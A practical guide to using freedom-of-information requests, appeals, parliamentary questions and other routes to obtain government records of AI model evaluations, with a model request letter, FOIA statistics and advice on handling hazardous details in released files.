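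British ministers' meetings are easy to look up. The DSIT (2025) list for July to September 2025 shows that Peter Kyle met Anthropic on 30 July, with the purpose listed as "Meeting to discuss AI". Even an entry this short includes the minister, company and date needed to request records of the meeting.

Other entries give a better idea of what people discussed. DSIT's list for January to March 2025 includes an "Introductory meeting on AI capability" with Helsing, a German defence company. The entry for OpenAI's meeting on 10 February names Sam Altman and Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, so the conversation was probably about policy. Searching the whole list for a company's name helps, because the company may be one of thirty attendees at a roundtable.

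These lists leave out meetings that only officials attended, which are often more technical. Disclosure logs can fill some of the gaps and may show that someone has already obtained the record. In November 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) put tens of thousands of its records on one searchable website, according to HHS (2026), which could help someone studying medical AI. Government contracts are another lead. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a procurement notice, shows that Britain's AI Security Institute sought outside help with testing those capabilities.

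Requesters should send requests to the body that tests models rather than the one that makes policy about them. In the United States that is usually CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. According to Tom's Hardware, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, and had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. In Britain the testing body is the AI Security Institute, and it makes sense to ask both the Cabinet Office and DSIT, which used to house the institute.

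If several bodies attended a meeting, researchers and journalists should send the same request to each, since each body may redact its copy differently, as two Australian departments did with a brief on Anthropic.

### Why broad requests fail

In December 2025 someone asked the Australian Treasury for three years of briefs and senior officials' emails containing both "NDIS" (the national disability insurance scheme) and "AUKUS" (a defence pact with Britain and the United States). Although the request excluded duplicates and calendar invitations, officials found more than 5,000 documents, not counting attachments, according to the Australian Treasury's *Freedom of Information Request* (2025).

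An official estimated that it would take over 100 hours to work out which documents were relevant, but at the official's assumed rate of two minutes per document, it would take more than 160 hours. The Treasury said it intended to refuse the request unless the requester narrowed it within 14 days, and that it would treat silence as a withdrawal. It sent this notice on 23 December, so a requester who took a long Christmas holiday could have missed the deadline and lost the request.

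The Treasury suggested a shorter date range, a single type of document or a more specific subject. All three would also improve many requests about AI. In March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, asked NIST for all communications between its AI Safety Institute and any member of the institute's large consortium that contained words such as "misinformation". A keyword request like this can turn up emails that nobody outside knew about, but it is a poor way to get a test result, because the result may not contain the keyword and the search will return hundreds of irrelevant emails.

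### A model request

The request below is for an American meeting about testing a model before its release. The company, model and date are invented.

> To the FOIA Officer, National Institute of Standards and Technology: Under the Freedom of Information Act, 5 U.S.C. § 552, I request the following records of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dated 1 September to 31 October 2026, concerning its meeting with Example AI on or around 14 October 2026 about the pre-release evaluation of Model X: (1) the agenda and list of attendees; (2) notes or summaries, including handwritten notes; (3) slides and documents that Example AI showed at the meeting or sent for it, including email attachments; and (4) records sufficient to show, for each evaluation discussed, its name and date, the version of the model, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the overall score. I do not seek test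 questions, prompts, computer code or instructions that could help someone cause harm. Please release every part that you can reasonably separate from exempt material, especially the facts in item 4. For each record you withhold, please give its date, author, length and exemption, and the harm you expect from release. Please contact me before refusing this request as too broad or unclear. If one record needs another body's review, please send the others without waiting. I am a journalist and will publish the records free of charge. I request a fee waiver because they will help the public understand how the government examines AI models. If you refuse the waiver, I will pay up to $100. Please ask me before exceeding that amount.

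Each phrase is there to prevent a particular refusal or delay:

| Wording | Problem it is meant to avoid |
|---|---|
| The named centre, company, model and meeting | A refusal because the request does not "reasonably describe" the records |
| 1 September to 31 October | A refusal because the search is too large; the range still catches an earlier test report and notes typed up later |
| "On or around" | A reply of "no records" because the date was a day out |
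| "Including handwritten notes" and "email attachments" | A search that covers only formal minutes and the text of emails |
| "Showed at the meeting or sent for it" | The omission of slides that the company brought in person |
| "Records sufficient to show" | A reply that FOIA does not require officials to answer questions |
| The list of things not sought | A security or trade-secret claim over the whole file |
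| "Reasonably separate" | The withholding of a full report because most of it is exempt |
| Date, author, length, exemption and harm | An unexplained refusal that is hard to appeal |
| "Contact me before refusing" | A closed request that a phone call could have saved |
| "Without waiting" | A delay to every record because the company objects to one |
| The fee paragraph | A pause while the agency asks who will pay |

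Some of this wording is adapted from Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), the letters behind the lawsuit over the White House framework. Protect Democracy also asked which search terms officials used and where they searched. That information can help challenge a poor search, but requesting it separately afterwards is less likely to delay the original request.

An agency can withhold records under an exemption that properly applies, however carefully the request is worded. It does not have to provide a Vaughn index until someone sues. Item 4 matters most because the facts requested there make sense on their own. A requester who doesn't know the date of a meeting could first ask for two months of calendar entries, then send this request.

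In Britain, a request doesn't need a paragraph about fees, but a central government department can refuse one that would cost more than £600, or 24 hours of staff time, to answer. The request should also ask officials to explain how they weighed the public interest.

### Appealing and publishing

Narrow appeals work best. If an agency withholds a whole evaluation report, the requester can ask again for the facts in item 4 alone. Anyone who drafts an appeal with a chatbot should check that the cited cases exist.

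American requesters can also ask for free mediation from the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), the federal FOIA ombudsman. OGIS (2026) reports that it handled 6,061 cases in the year to September 2025 and closed 99% within 90 days, though a closed case does not necessarily mean the requester got the records. It is safer to file the appeal on time, even if mediation is still under way.

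Requesters should publish the original files along with the request and the agency's letters, so readers can check quotations in context. They should do this even when the notes match what the company said in public, because news coverage tends to leave those cases out.

### How long it takes and what it costs

American agencies received a record 1,707,197 FOIA requests in the 2025 fiscal year, 14% more than the year before, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). Full-time FOIA staff fell 14%, to 4,823. The backlog of overdue requests grew 27%, to 339,671.

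A simple request took 49 days on average and an appeal took 94, so someone who needed both would wait about 143 days, in which time a developer could release another model or two. Times varied widely between agencies. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, averaged between 20 and 30 days for simple requests, while the Education Department averaged 171. A request involving a company's secrets may go into the slower "complex" queue, where about a quarter of requests took more than 100 days.

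Agencies found no records for nearly 30% of the requests they processed and refused 3% entirely under an exemption. These figures cover all subjects, and the Department of Homeland Security alone received 60% of requests, so exemptions probably matter more for requests about AI. It still helps to confirm that a meeting happened and that the agency attended before preparing legal arguments.

Fees are a minor obstacle by comparison. Agencies collected about $2.5 million in total, or roughly $1.50 per processed request, and closed fewer than 0.5% of requests for fee-related reasons. Journalists normally pay only for copying, and university researchers may qualify for the same treatment.

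Requesters sometimes struggle even to deliver a request. *Is There Anyone Who Can Respond to My FOIA Requests?* (Shaw, 2026) describes bounced emails and broken websites, and reports that more than 600 federal information specialists had resigned or lost their jobs since the start of President Trump's second term. Requesters should therefore get written confirmation that their request arrived.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Tackling the Root Causes of Delays for Government Information*, Michele Kimball blames delays on huge and repetitive requests as well as agencies' poor technology. Sending the same request to four bodies adds to the delays, which is another reason to keep the request short.

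### Agencies' use of AI to process requests

Agencies are using AI to work through the backlog of FOIA requests. Customs and Border Protection is acquiring a tool from Google, the Interior Department uses one from Microsoft, and the Justice Department uses one from Veritone, according to *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026), a summary of a Washington Post investigation. Employees still review what the software recommends.

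HHS has given the most detail about how well such a system works. In one test, its software processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, or about 11 per page, according to HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*. In the pages they checked, human reviewers found no names, personal addresses or identifying numbers that the software had missed.

That result shows the software protects privacy well, but not whether it blacks out too much. A system that redacted every word would pass the check. HHS also reports an error rate below 5% without defining an error. It says human analysts approve every suggestion, but reviewing each of those redactions for even five seconds would take more than 200 hours. Analysts under pressure to clear a backlog may simply accept most of them. David Cullier, a FOIA expert at the University of Florida, told the Post that AI could give the government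 "a very powerful tool for secrecy".

Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has spent more than a decade on FOIA cases for journalists, proposes two safeguards in *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. Agencies should first judge the risk of using AI at each step of handling a request, by how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. Acknowledging a request or removing duplicates is low-risk, while the decisions at the core of FOIA are high-risk. Agencies should then test whether using AI leads them to release more non-exempt information, and to release it faster.

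Marshall also wants the government to treat the use of AI to process FOIA requests as "high-impact", a category that requires extra precautions. Under a 2025 federal memo, this use is not presumed to be high-impact. The legal researcher Ronald Capaldi would add audits of the software and public explanations of how agencies use it, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study*.

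Marshall's second safeguard would address the weakness in HHS's test. An agency could give the same files to experienced staff and to the software, then count the passages that only the software withheld. Until agencies publish such comparisons, a requester who receives an oddly redacted page can appeal and ask that a person review it from scratch.

### What alignment researchers can add

Evaluation results are easy to misread. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete "apprentice-level" hacking tasks 50% of the time on average. That figure was a success rate on tasks the institute chose. It doesn't show that AI could do half of an apprentice's job, as a reporter might write, and it is now a year out of date.

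Success rates also depend on how many attempts the model gets at each task. Suppose officials' notes record that a model succeeded in 10% of attempts at a cyberattack, while the developer's website gives a success rate of 65%. Both figures could accurately describe the same capability if the developer gave the model ten independent tries at each task and counted any success, because a 10% chance per try gives about a 65% chance of at least one success.

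In July 2026 the AI Security Institute warned that tests with small computing budgets may also understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A researcher would also want to know whether the testers had switched off the model's safeguards and which tools the model could use.

Researchers can recognise when a remark that seems dull to others is significant. If a developer told officials that AI had made its research "nearly twice as fast", someone who knew Anthropic's safety policy would notice that this was close to the policy's warning threshold and ask whether the speaker was using the same measure.

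A shared table makes this work much easier. Each row should hold one claim, with its date, speaker, audience, model version, measure and source link. Researchers can fill in the public claims before any records arrive, which makes it harder to choose only the claims that contradict the records. The table also makes it quick to check whether a difference meets the conditions for a capability gap.

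A researcher may help a reporter most by saying that there is no story. But reporters should ask researchers about conflicts of interest, since many people who understand these evaluations have worked for a developer or depend on one for access to its models.

### What reporters can add

Sources can tell reporters things that officials refuse to put in writing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that British ministers would not say which models the AI Security Institute had tested, but that people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times about Mythos 5.1. A source can also tell a reporter that a document exists, so that the reporter can request it by name.

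Before publishing, a reporter should send the developer the exact passage and ask whether it describes the same version and measure as the public claim. This is fair to the company and may prevent a mistake. The reply can also contain news, as the British government's comment to ITPro about GPT-6 Astra did.

News organisations often have lawyers who can handle an appeal or answer a threat from a company. A researcher working alone could look for a non-profit partner, as IPVM did when the American Civil Liberties Union defended it over the Evolv documents.

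### Handling details that could help an attacker

Released files may contain dangerous information, particularly if officials made a mistake. Some of it could help someone attack people or computers, such as a working exploit, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, or a missing step in making a weapon. Other information could spoil a test, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, said it kept its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

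The model request reduces the problem by excluding such details. When files arrive, one person should read everything in them, including attachments, hidden text and anything recoverable from under redactions, before anyone uploads them. An independent specialist, not the developer, should judge doubtful passages, because a company can call an embarrassing result dangerous, as Evolv did with its scanner's failures.

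In most cases the reporter can publish the model, date, score and type of harm, and leave out the method. If a file describes an unfixed software flaw, the reporter should tell whoever maintains the software and allow time for a fix. If the agency released the passage by accident, the reporter should tell the agency too, since it may send the same file to the next person who asks. The reporter's redactions should look different from the government's and carry a short explanation, so readers know who removed what.

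### Other routes when FOI fails

Parliamentary questions get quick replies. In October 2025 a British minister took eight days to reply that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after (Parallel Parliament). Questions about named models have been less successful. In March 2026 a member of parliament asked what information the department held on the institute's assessment of xAI's Grok, and the minister again declined to say (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

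An FOI request can follow up on a minister's evasive answer, which cannot itself be appealed. British public bodies must normally either say whether they hold the information or cite an exemption that lets them refuse to confirm or deny it. The requester can then challenge the exemption.

Legislative hearings allow follow-up questions, and US congressional committees can demand documents. Researchers can give committee staff precise questions, such as "What did this version score before you added safeguards?" But committees choose their own subjects, and a witness can answer at length without giving a number.

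Court cases can produce better documents because each side can force the other to hand over evidence. Even the first filing, the complaint, may help. Protect Democracy's request took its detail about Anthropic's 90-minute deadline from a complaint in another company's lawsuit against the government. But a complaint contains only one side's allegations, so an internal email attached as an exhibit is much stronger evidence. Judges can seal exhibits that contain trade secrets, and many cases settle before either side files any exhibits.

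Whistleblowers can reveal things no outsider would know to ask about, as two employees did at Theranos. They also take the greatest personal risk. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to managers, the state's Attorney General or federal authorities, but it does not cover telling a reporter. A potential source should talk to a lawyer before sending anything.

A reporter can use a whistleblower's information to write a better FOI request, but has to word it carefully. If only four people know a document's title, using that title in the request could expose the source. Asking for all evaluation reports from the same month is safer, even if it takes longer.
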